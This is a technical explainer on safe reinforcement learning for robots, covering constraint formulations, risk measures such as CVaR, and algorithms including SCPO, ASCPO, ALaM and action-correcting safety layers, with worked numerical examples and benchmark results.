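# Safe reinforcement learning with per-step constraints: risk measures and constraint manifolds

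## Safety at every step and safety on average

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The action and chance together determine the next state. For a robot arm, the state might include the joint angles, the joint speeds and the positions of nearby objects. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish.

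Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some behaviour is unacceptable however much reward it brings. A designer could add a penalty to the reward each time, say, a robot hits something, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right size of penalty before training. A small penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and a severe one may stop it from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if it eventually yields a safe policy. Results in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) support the first reason. When they trained a simulated humanoid to squat, a penalty of the right weight did about as well as their constrained method, but the right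 weight depended heavily on the task, and larger penalties made training unstable on a drone task.

The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which separates the safety requirement from the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose costs stay within the limits.

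Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the field's standard formalism and built OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments based on it. Simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. By default, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps.

### Three kinds of constraint

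A cost limit is only one way to write down a safety requirement. Let k(s) be a constraint function: a number computed from the state, positive if the state violates the requirement and zero or negative if it does not. For a car that must not touch a wall, k could be minus the distance to the wall. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set three forms side by side:

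- The stepwise constraint: k(s_t) ≤ 0 at every time step t.
- The chance constraint: P(k(s_t) > 0) ≤ η at every time step t, where η is a small probability.
- The cumulative constraint: E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t)] ≤ d, where c is the cost of a state and d is the budget.

In the cumulative form, Günster and colleagues sum k itself, while most other work uses a cost that is never negative, such as max(k, 0) or a 1 for each violation. Because k is negative in safe states, summing it means that ten steps well away from the wall can offset one collision.

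Many physical requirements must hold at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Whether letting go is acceptable depends only on the current state. Dropping the glass once fails the task permanently, even if the previous thousand steps were safe.

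No policy can satisfy the stepwise constraint in a world with enough randomness. If a gust of wind of any strength is possible, every drone near an obstacle has some probability of hitting it. Günster and colleagues use chance constraints for this reason. The cumulative constraint is convenient because it has the same mathematical form as the reward objective, so the algorithms that maximise expected reward can be used with little change.

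### When one constraint implies another

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations and ask which yield the same policies and which are stricter versions of others. They assume throughout that costs are never negative.

A policy that never violates the stepwise constraint has violation probability zero at every step and total cost zero, so it also satisfies any chance constraint and any budget. A budget guarantees the stepwise constraint only if the budget is zero. Non-negative costs sum to zero only if each of them is zero, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Some experiments use this fact, such as those in *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, which run every baseline algorithm with a cost threshold of 0.

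A chance constraint at every step also implies a budget on expected cost. If each violating step costs 1 and γ is 1, the expected cost of an episode is the sum of the violation probabilities of its steps. A limit of 2.5% at each of 1,000 steps therefore implies an expected cost of at most 25. A budget of 25 does not imply the 2.5% limit, because it restricts only the sum of the probabilities. A policy could stay within that budget while violating with certainty at 25 particular steps and never at the others.

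Designers often care about the probability that an episode contains any violation. By the union bound, this probability is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.05 violating steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes are free of violations. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because an upper bound of 25 on a probability is uninformative. A policy with violations in just 5% of its episodes can still have an expected cost of 50, if those episodes are 1,000 steps long and it violates the constraint at every step. Mestres and colleagues conclude that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a tight enough budget implies the probability limit.

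They also show that discounting weakens this argument for long episodes. When γ is below 1, late violations count for little, so the bound on the probability grows by a factor equal to the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 2,300. Dividing the budget by the same factor corrects for this but makes the policy much more cautious.

The survey shows that a cumulative constraint can be converted exactly into a constraint on each step if the threshold may change over time. For example, if every episode has an undiscounted budget of 25, then after ten violations that cost 1 each, 15 units remain and the next step may cost at most 15. An episode stays within its budget if and only if it obeys this changing limit at every step. If the budget only has to hold in expectation, the expected cost of a step must not exceed the expected remainder. The conversion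 is useful for building algorithms. Yang and colleagues describe how Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can take it into account. A budget still differs from an ordinary stepwise constraint, because when each step costs at most 1, the limit has no real effect until the budget runs out, after which it forbids any violation.

### Two policies with the same average

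A worked example with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 violating steps per episode shows how much an average can hide. This budget is common. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a limit of 25 in mean cost to every environment of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 as the target for a safe policy. The limit is a real restriction, since TRPO, an algorithm without constraints, averaged a cost of about 46 on one navigation task and 202 on a harder one in the OmniSafe tests.

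Policy A violates the constraint on 25 steps in every episode. Policy B has no violations in 39 out of 40 episodes but violates the constraint on all 1,000 steps of the other one. Both average 25 violations per episode, so both satisfy a CMDP budget of 25.

Telling policies A and B apart requires looking at the distribution of the cost as well as its mean. Two standard measures for this come from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that an episode stays at or below with probability at least α, that is, the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α, where Z is the random cost of an episode. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so at level 0.9 it is the average over the worst tenth. Every episode under policy A costs 25, so its CVaR at this level is also 25. Under policy B, the worst tenth of 40 typical episodes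 consists of one episode that costs 1,000 and three that cost 0, so its CVaR is 250.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of violating steps per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| VaR at level 0.9 | 25 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 25 | 250 |
| Meets k(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step | no | no |

Policy B looks perfect when measured by VaR at this level, because its disasters happen less than one time in ten and VaR leaves out everything beyond the cut-off. At level 0.98, policy B's VaR jumps to 1,000. CVaR takes the outcomes beyond the cut-off into account. It is also never smaller than the mean, so a limit on CVaR always implies the same limit on the expected cost.

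Papers differ in how they define CVaR and in what they mean by α. Many, including Günster and colleagues' paper, define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above the VaR. This agrees with the worst-share definition when the cost has a continuous distribution, but for policy B, whose VaR is 0, it would average over all episodes and give 25. Ray and colleagues, among others, use α for the size of the tail, so their α of 0.1 corresponds to a level of 0.9.

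Which policy is worse depends on the harm. If a violation is a light contact with a soft barrier, policy B's one bad episode in 40 may be tolerable while policy A's frequent contact is not. If damage builds up during a long violation, policy B is the dangerous one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to expected cost because it equates rare severe events with frequent mild ones, and propose a metric based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. Policy B violates with probability 2.5% at each step, so it satisfies a chance constraint with η = 0.025. Policy A satisfies it only if its 25 violations are equally likely to occur at every step of the episode; if they always come in the first 25 steps, the probability at those steps is 1. Both policies break the stepwise constraint, which is not equivalent to a chance constraint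 with any η above zero or to an expected-cost constraint with any budget above zero.

### Safe now and safe later

Even a stepwise constraint doesn't keep the agent safe if the agent checks it only at the present moment. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking deceleration, so here it is 100/10 = 10 m. At 6 m from the wall, k, which is minus the distance, is −6, so the state counts as safe. Yet even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall about 0.7 seconds later at about 6.3 m/s. The constraint holds until the collision, which the controller can no longer prevent.

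A state is safe if k(s) ≤ 0 now. It is feasible under a policy if it and all the states that follow under that policy are safe, so the same state can be feasible under one policy but not another. At 12 m from the wall, a policy that brakes fully at once stops with 2 m to spare, so the state is feasible under it. A policy that coasts for half a second first uses up 5 m and crashes because the remaining 7 m is too short to stop in. At 6 m, the state is not feasible under any policy.

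Yang and colleagues study a version of this task with stronger brakes and trace failures to two causes. The first is a badly designed constraint. They test a controller that uses a model of the car to plan five steps (half a second) ahead, minimising braking effort while requiring only that the distance stay positive over those steps. The controller keeps driving towards the obstacle until it comes within this short horizon, by which time the brakes can no longer stop the car in time. Requiring the distance to be at least v²/(2b) fixes this, because that condition on the present state already accounts for all later states. The second cause is an insufficiently trained policy. With a suitable constraint, a reinforcement learning policy still drove into states from which it could not recover after 50 training steps, but stayed within bounds after 10,000.

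A simple formula from school physics gives the right condition for a car and a fixed wall. Nobody has such a formula for a robot arm that works near a moving person, so the agent has to learn from data which states lead to danger.

### Value functions, actor-critic algorithms and multipliers

The standard tool for predicting long-term outcomes is the value function, V(s) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s on under a given policy. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can therefore learn from single transitions, without waiting for the end of the episode, by moving its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The same procedure estimates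 future cost if costs replace rewards, and some methods estimate the whole distribution of that cost instead of only its mean. The discount factor γ limits how far ahead the estimate reaches. At γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away has 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one, and one 500 steps away has less than 0.01.

Actor-critic algorithms train two networks together. The critic estimates Q(s, a). The actor is the policy, and each update shifts its parameters in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of its actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm by Haarnoja and colleagues, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actor's choices are, so that the actor keeps trying varied actions instead of settling on one too early. SAC is also "off-policy", meaning that it can train on transitions from older versions of the policy. It stores past transitions in a replay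 buffer and trains on random batches of them. Reusing this data saves a good deal of interaction with the environment, which matters a lot on a physical robot. The usual extension for safety adds a second critic that estimates cost.

A Lagrange multiplier combines the two critics into one objective. It is a number λ ≥ 0 that works as a price per unit of cost. With J_r for the expected reward of a policy π and J_c for its expected cost, the problem becomes

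max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the actor to increase reward minus λ times cost. The second raises λ if the cost is above the budget d and lowers it if the cost is below. The designer thus chooses an easily understood budget, and training searches for the penalty weight. With SAC as the base, this algorithm is called SAC-Lag, and it is known to oscillate. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that once the policy is within the budget, λ shrinks, the reward term dominates, and the policy drifts back over the budget.

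Multipliers reduce costs, but they also reduce reward. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a popular algorithm that keeps each policy update small, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier, on 18 Safety Gym environments. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian had, on average, 2.6% of plain PPO's excess cost over the budget and 24% of its reward. However, its cost per step over the whole of training was still about a quarter of plain PPO's, because the agent learned to be safer largely by acting unsafely first.

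### Why learning without violations needs prior knowledge

Safe exploration means satisfying the constraints throughout training, not only with the final policy. No algorithm can guarantee this for an agent that starts with no information. Suppose two buildings are identical except that the left corridor ends in an open shaft in one, and the right corridor does in the other. A robot with no map, no sensor that detects shafts and no record of earlier visits cannot tell the buildings apart before its first fall, so it turns left with the same probability p in both. It falls with probability p in the first building and 1 − p in the second, and at least one of these is one half or more. The robot could stay where it is, but that helps only if the designer has already established that standing still is safe.

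Günster and colleagues list the constraints themselves, the robot's dynamics and previously collected data as possible sources of the required knowledge. Zhao and colleagues divide the methods that are safe during training into two groups. In the first, the designer uses prior knowledge of the environment to define a set of safe policies, and the algorithm projects the policy back whenever an update leaves that set. In the second, training starts from a policy that is already safe and expands into a new region only once the data confirm that the region is safe. The second approach needs less prior knowledge, but its exploration is more cautious.

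Algorithms that constrain every step are more likely to guarantee safety during training than those that constrain only an expected total. Of the 18 algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' table that learn online under an expected cumulative budget, only one has a guarantee during training, compared with seven of the eight that impose a fixed limit at every step with probability one. These guarantees are conditional, and surveys do not always agree on how to treat the conditions. Wachi and colleagues list a method by Cheng and colleagues as safe during training, but Zhao and colleagues class it as safe only after convergence and note that its guarantee depends on a known form of dynamics and a well-calibrated model of the remaining error.

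Mestres and colleagues prove, without assuming a model of the dynamics, that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the constraint by at most a small margin. This margin depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. The constraint limits an expected cost or the probability of a violation in an episode, so single violations remain possible throughout training. The number of episodes the proof requires grows with the number of policy parameters. The experiments used fewer episodes than the proof requires, but violations stayed rare. They trained a humanoid and a drone entirely in simulation, then transferred the policies to the machines without further learning. When a simulator is accurate enough for this, violations during training cause no damage. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be too inaccurate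 for tasks that involve people, whose reactions are hard to simulate, so an agent would have to learn these tasks on the real system.

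## Constrained policy updates without a dynamics model

CMDP algorithms limit a sum of costs because value functions estimate sums. A stepwise constraint limits the largest cost in an episode, because if the worst step stays within the limit, every other step does too. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how to write the largest cost as a sum, so their algorithm, SCPO, can limit it with the usual tools for training policies. SCPO needs only a cost signal after each step, without a model of the dynamics or a formula for the constraint.

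### Writing the worst step as a sum

SCPO adds one number to the state: M, the highest cost so far in the episode. After each step with cost C, the algorithm computes the increment

D = max(C − M, 0)

and raises M by D. Suppose the first four steps of an episode cost 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The increments are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and they sum to 0.5, the cost of the worst step. An ordinary sum of the costs would be 0.8.

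The state has to include M, the largest violation so far in the episode, because the increment depends on the past. A violation of 0.3 adds 0.3 to an episode with no earlier violations and nothing to one that has already reached 0.5. As a result, after a violation of 0.5, the constraint no longer discourages further violations up to that size. If every violation has size 1, the constraint discourages only the first one in each episode.

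SCPO requires the expected sum of increments to be at most a limit w. Zhao and colleagues present this as equivalent to limiting the expected cost of each step, but it is stricter. If one of an episode's two steps, chosen with equal probability, costs 1 and the other costs 0, each step has an expected cost of 0.5, but the expected maximum is 1. They use the maximum because, with a separate constraint for every step, the computation grows almost with the cube of the episode's length.

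Each SCPO update changes the policy only a little. Like TRPO, SCPO considers only new policies inside a "trust region", which means that their action probabilities differ from those of the old policy by at most δ on average, measured by the KL divergence. Within this region, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

J_D(π_old) + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) ε √(δ/2) ≤ w.

The first term is the expected worst cost under the old policy, which the agent estimates from recent episodes. The second is an estimate of how the new policy's actions will change that cost. The advantage A_D is how much an action adds to the worst cost compared with the old policy's average action, and the expectation sums this over the steps of an episode. This estimate has some error because it uses states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. The third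 term allows for this error, where H is the length of the episode and ε is the largest expected advantage in any state. Zhao and colleagues prove that a new policy that satisfies the inequality has an expected worst cost of at most w.

The allowance is large, about 200 times ε for episodes of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.02, the settings used in the experiments described below. The proof also does not cover updates where no policy in the trust region satisfies the inequality, which is likely early in training, when the policy is still close to random.

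### From the expected maximum to a high probability

A limit on the expected worst cost can still hide rare disasters. Suppose the worst cost is 0.05 in every episode under one policy, while under another it is 0 in 95% of episodes and 1 in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.05. To tell them apart, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the variance to the constraint. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires

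E + kV ≤ w,

where E and V are the mean and variance of an episode's worst cost and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 7, the value in their experiments, the left side is 0.05 for the first policy and 0.05 + 7 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.38 for the second. A limit of 0.1 therefore accepts the first and rejects the second.

The guarantee comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by more than t is at most V/(V + t²). Setting t = kV turns this into 1/(k²V + 1). Since V differs between policies, Zhao and colleagues replace it with ψ, the smallest variance that any policy has. The worst cost of an episode then stays at or below E + kV with probability at least

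1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1).

This requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but ψ must be above zero, and the confidence is high only if k²ψ is large. A policy that is almost always safe has a small variance, so the formula gives only a weak guarantee for it. For the second policy above, V alone gives a confidence of 70%, although the true probability is 95%. If every cost is either 0 or 1, the variance is at most 0.25, so the guaranteed confidence for k = 7 is at most about 92%. The confidence also depends on the unit in which the designer measures the cost. A constraint on the mean plus k standard deviations would avoid both problems and guarantee 98% for k = 7, but it would be tighter whenever the standard deviation is below 1.

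ASCPO also has to predict the variance of a policy before running it. It splits the variance into the spread among episodes with the same starting state and the spread between the averages of different starting states, then bounds how much an update can change each. In theory, every policy that solves the resulting optimisation problem meets the limit with the stated probability, so the guarantee applies during training as well as at the end.

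Zhao and colleagues take several shortcuts in their implementation because the exact bounds would allow only tiny updates and contain maxima over all states, which are hard to estimate. They set some of these terms by hand and replace some maxima with averages. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only reduces the cost. These choices work well in practice, but the theorem no longer applies to the resulting algorithm.

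The critic is also difficult to train because all increments after an episode's worst step are zero, so most of the values it has to learn are zero too. The remaining increase can only shrink as an episode goes on, so ASCPO penalises the critic for predictions that rise. In tests on four tasks, this penalty made costs fall faster.

### Tests on seven simulated robots

The experiments use GUARD, an extension of Safety Gym with more robots and obstacles. The seven robots include a point mass, a three-link swimmer, a drone, an arm and a four-legged walker. Each has to reach a goal while avoiding circular or spherical hazards, solid pillars or moving "ghosts". The cost for a hazard is how far the robot has entered it, and the cost for a pillar is 1 for every step in contact.

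Zhao and colleagues compared ASCPO with 11 other algorithms on 19 combinations of robot and obstacles, with six million training steps and two random seeds for each. All the safe algorithms had a cost limit of 0. The table gives the mean total cost per episode at the end of training for six of the tasks. TRPO has no cost constraint, and CPO, an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, limits the expected sum of costs within a trust region.

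| Task | TRPO | CPO | SCPO | ASCPO | Lowest of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.622 | 0.196 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.092 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.358 | 0.845 | 3.256 | 0.434 | 0.340 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.775 | 0.811 | 1.009 | 0.763 | 0.578 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.231 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Arm, 8 hazards | 1.069 | 0.549 | 0.671 | 0.266 | 0.300 |

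ASCPO usually had the lowest cost, and it kept its reward close to that of TRPO. SCPO was less consistent, and it lost over a third of the reward on two of the easiest tasks, which had a single hazard or a single ghost. ASCPO also had failures. For example, on the swimmer task with eight hazards, it did barely better than TRPO, and seven of the 11 other algorithms had lower costs.

With eight pillars, SCPO's result is worse than with no constraint. One possible reason is that contacts after the first add nothing to the running maximum, while the table counts every contact. However, ASCPO uses the same increments and did much better. With two seeds, the difference could partly be chance.

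A limit of 0 on the expected maximum rules out every violation, as does a budget of zero, so CPO and SCPO have the same set of feasible policies. The results therefore show which algorithm gets closer to that set, not which constraint is better. For ASCPO, the limit contradicts the theory. If every policy has a variance of at least ψ > 0, then E + kV is above zero for every policy, and none can satisfy the constraint.

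Zhao and colleagues also combine reward and cost into one score relative to TRPO, and ASCPO leads on it by a wide margin. The score divides TRPO's cost by the algorithm's cost, so the costs on individual tasks are better evidence than the average score, which a single task with a cost near zero can dominate.

None of the robots learned safely. With eight pillars, ASCPO's cost per step averaged 0.0106 over all of training, which means the robot was in contact with a pillar for about 64,000 of the six million steps. With TRPO, it was in contact for about 130,000.

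### A multiplier for every state

SCPO and ASCPO each limit a single number that summarises all starting states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead imposes a separate constraint on each starting state. The function F(s) is the discounted number of violations that follow from state s under the current policy. It is zero if and only if s is feasible, so the constraint is F(s) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.

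A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of one constraint, so a constraint for each state needs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. A single multiplier would be too large in open space, where it would make the policy too cautious, and too small next to an obstacle. A continuous state space contains infinitely many states, so a neural network has to learn λ as a function of s. Ma and colleagues introduced such a network in 2021 with their Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC). A trust-region version of FAC had the lowest cost in the eight-pillar task above, but Ma and colleagues named oscillation during training as a main limitation.

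The multiplier λ(s) oscillates because the policy responds to it with a delay. The standard update raises λ(s) in proportion to the violation, so λ(s) keeps growing while the policy is unsafe and may overshoot before the policy's behaviour changes. It then falls, and the violations return. The single multiplier in SAC-Lag oscillates in the same way, but representing λ(s) with a network makes the swings worse. Raising λ at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby. Once the policy avoids the hazard, data from there become rare, and the network may stop outputting a high λ there. A gradient step on the network's weights also does not change λ(s) by the amount the theory prescribes, because the size of the change depends on the network's gradient.

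Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, makes two changes. The first is a quadratic penalty, which turns the ordinary Lagrangian into an "augmented" one. For a state with F(s) > 0, the penalty is now

λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)²,

where ρ is a positive penalty factor. The price of a small additional violation is the derivative of this expression with respect to F, which is λ(s) + ρF(s). If λ is 0.2, F is 0.4 and ρ is 5, the price is 2.2 instead of 0.2. The extra part responds to a violation at once, without waiting for λ to catch up, and vanishes when the violation does. The quadratic term also makes the objective curve upwards around the solution, which damps the swings of the policy.

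The second change is that ALaM trains the network by regression. For each state, the theory gives a target for the next multiplier, max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0), which is again 2.2 in the example. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and this target. ALaM updates the network only once every 200 policy updates, so that the policy has time to adjust to the current multipliers. While the violations are too large, ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

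Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the sequence of policies is feasible and has the highest reward among feasible policies. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the networks can represent the required functions exactly and that the policy is fully optimised at every iteration. It also assumes that the reward is concave and F convex in the policy, which rules out inferior local solutions. These two conditions do not generally hold for neural network policies. For an ordinary CMDP, a change of variables from the policy to the frequencies of states and actions makes the problem convex, but Zhang and colleagues say that extending this to a constraint for every state is difficult. The theorem guarantees feasibility only in the limit and does not bound the number of violations before that.

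They tested ALaM with SAC as the base algorithm on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots had to obey a speed limit, reach a goal, circle within boundaries or press buttons. Each task had five seeds, and each run lasted four million steps. The seven baselines included SAC-Lag, FAC with SAC as its base, and two other methods for stabilising multipliers. ALaM had the best combination of reward and cost, averaged over the tasks and the last tenth of training. SAC-Lag and FAC oscillated strongly, while the two stabilised methods oscillated less but often sacrificed reward. When the standard multiplier update was restored and the quadratic penalty kept, training became less stable and performance fell, so the regression contributes to the result. The averages use scores scaled between the best and worst algorithm on each task, so the algorithm with the top safety score had the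 fewest violations of those tested but may still have had some.

The experiments also relax the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1, to keep the policies from becoming too conservative. At a starting state, with a discount factor of 0.99, this would allow a violation that was certain to happen 230 steps later. In practice, the algorithm applies the limit to states from the replay buffer, which include states much closer to the violation. The tolerance also allows λ(s) to decrease. F is never negative, so with a limit of 0, the target for λ(s) could never be lower than its current value, and λ(s) would stay too high if it overshot.

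The multipliers that ALaM learned make physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, λ rose around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. λ fell inside the obstacle, because a faster robot leaves sooner. FAC's multipliers, by contrast, became almost uniformly high at high speeds.

### What safety at every step of learning requires

Safe exploration needs prior knowledge, which SCPO, ASCPO and ALaM do not use. The method in *Learn With Imagination* (2023) avoids violations during training with a filter that projects unsafe actions onto a safe set. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) use learning theory to determine how much prior knowledge is enough for safe exploration in one class of problems.

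Their agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. It knows neither the transition probabilities nor the safety cost of a transition, and observes only noisy measurements of the cost. No transition may exceed a fixed safety limit, in any episode. To make this possible, Shi and colleagues assume three things:

- The agent knows a safe policy to start from, including every state that this policy can reach and the safety costs along the way.
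- For every state and action, the agent knows which next states are possible, though not how likely each one is.
- Transition probabilities and safety costs are both linear functions of d known features, with unknown weights.

Without the first assumption, the agent could not avoid danger in its first episode. The second matters because the agent has to rule out every bad outcome of an action. If its list of possible next states omits an unsafe one, the agent may enter it. If the list includes an unsafe state that can't occur, the agent may never try the best action. The third lets the agent draw conclusions about untried transitions from those it has tried.

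The algorithm first explores using only the known safe policy. It then computes a cautious estimate for the cost of each transition, equal to the best guess plus a margin for uncertainty, and works backwards from the last step of the episode. It permits an action only if the cautious estimate is within the limit for every possible next state, and if each of those states has a permitted action. The agent therefore avoids states that are safe now but from which it can't rule out a later violation. As data accumulate, the margins shrink and more actions become available. Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p for any chosen p, the agent satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode.

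Safety alone would be easy, since the agent could repeat the known safe policy forever. The harder part is to learn a good policy too, and for this Shi and colleagues add two assumptions. Roughly, the features of the available actions must connect to those of the known safe action without gaps, so that the agent can extend its knowledge gradually, and similar actions must lead to similar rewards and similar later states. The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best safe policy, then grows at most in proportion to

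d^1.5 H³ √K / Δ,

apart from logarithmic factors. Δ is roughly the gap between the safety limit and the highest cost under the initial policy, minus an allowance for how much the outcomes of one action can differ. Four times as many episodes thus halve the bound on the average loss per episode, while half the gap doubles it. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable, because Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm can suffer a regret of order H/Δ². An agent whose only known safe policy runs close to the limit has little room for experiments.

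*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) drops the assumption of a known safe policy and assumes only that one exists and that the number of states S is finite. Zero violation during training is then impossible, so the paper measures the total violation, which adds up any excess of the visited state's cost over the safety threshold across all T steps of training. The agent treats states as safe until the data indicate otherwise, the opposite of Shi and colleagues' cautious approach, but plans backwards in a similar way to avoid states that could lead to danger. For long training, the total violation grows at most like √(ST), again apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. With 100 states, and leaving out constants, that is an average of 0.1 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.01 over a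 million. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the agent can identify these states more quickly, and the bound on the total violation grows with T only through logarithmic factors.

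## Correcting each action with a learned model

SCPO, ASCPO and ALaM make a policy safer by changing its parameters, and the robot then carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Other methods check each action before the robot moves and substitute a safer one if a learned model predicts that the action would lead to a violation. This can prevent violations even early in training, when the policy is still close to random, provided the model is already accurate enough.

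### A safety layer that looks one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a simple version on which several later methods build. They had in mind physical systems such as the cooling plant of a data centre, where temperatures must stay below a limit and logs of past operation exist. From such logs, a neural network learns how the next value of the constraint function depends on the action:

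k(s′) ≈ k(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

The action a is a list of numbers, such as motor forces, and s′ is the next state. The network computes the vector g(s) from the current state. Each entry of g(s) is the amount by which k rises per unit of the matching entry of a. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the actions that it classes as safe form a half-space, which means that they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The "safety layer" replaces the proposed action a₀ with the closest action in this half-space:

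minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to k(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ 0.

If a₀ already satisfies the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there is at right angles to it, against the direction of g. The answer therefore has the form a₀ − λg, and substituting this into k + gᵀa = 0 gives λ. One formula covers both cases:

a* = a₀ − λg, with λ = max(k + gᵀa₀, 0) / gᵀg.

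Suppose g = (1, 0), k = −0.1 and a₀ = (0.3, 0.4). The predicted next value of k is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, which violates the constraint. Since gᵀg = 1, λ is 0.2, and the corrected action is (0.1, 0.4), which gives a prediction of 0. The second entry does not change because it has no effect on k.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball had to follow a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task they trained g, a network with only ten hidden units, on 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then trained the policy with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs a single action instead of probabilities, and ran an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any of the ten runs per task. Without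 it, many did, even when the reward included a penalty near the walls. The layer also made learning faster. In the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned a useful policy only with the layer, because otherwise collisions kept ending the episodes before the ship found the target.

The random episodes included violations, since they stopped only when the ball or ship crossed a boundary. On a real plant, the operator would have to set a tighter limit during data collection and have a cautious controller take over when the system reached it. The variety of the data matters more than the accuracy of the fit. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, the prediction error fell but the layer performed worse. They saw no benefit from training g further alongside the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, does continue training g, because the policy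 gradually reaches states that the first data set did not cover.

### More than one constraint

With several constraints, the formula gives a λ for each, and the layer applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is optimal if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it forces a change to the action. In a corner, two can be active. If the example has a second constraint with g = (0, 1) and k = −0.1, its predicted value is 0.3, so its λ is 0.3, which is larger than the first constraint's 0.2. The layer then corrects only the second entry and returns (0.3, 0.1), which still violates the first constraint by 0.2. The closest action that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.1).

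Dalal and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that at most one constraint is active at a time, because usually only one obstacle is closest, and corners caused no trouble in their tasks. A numerical solver makes this assumption unnecessary, as does trying every combination of active constraints when there are few. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, has five constraints on three torques. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations to check.

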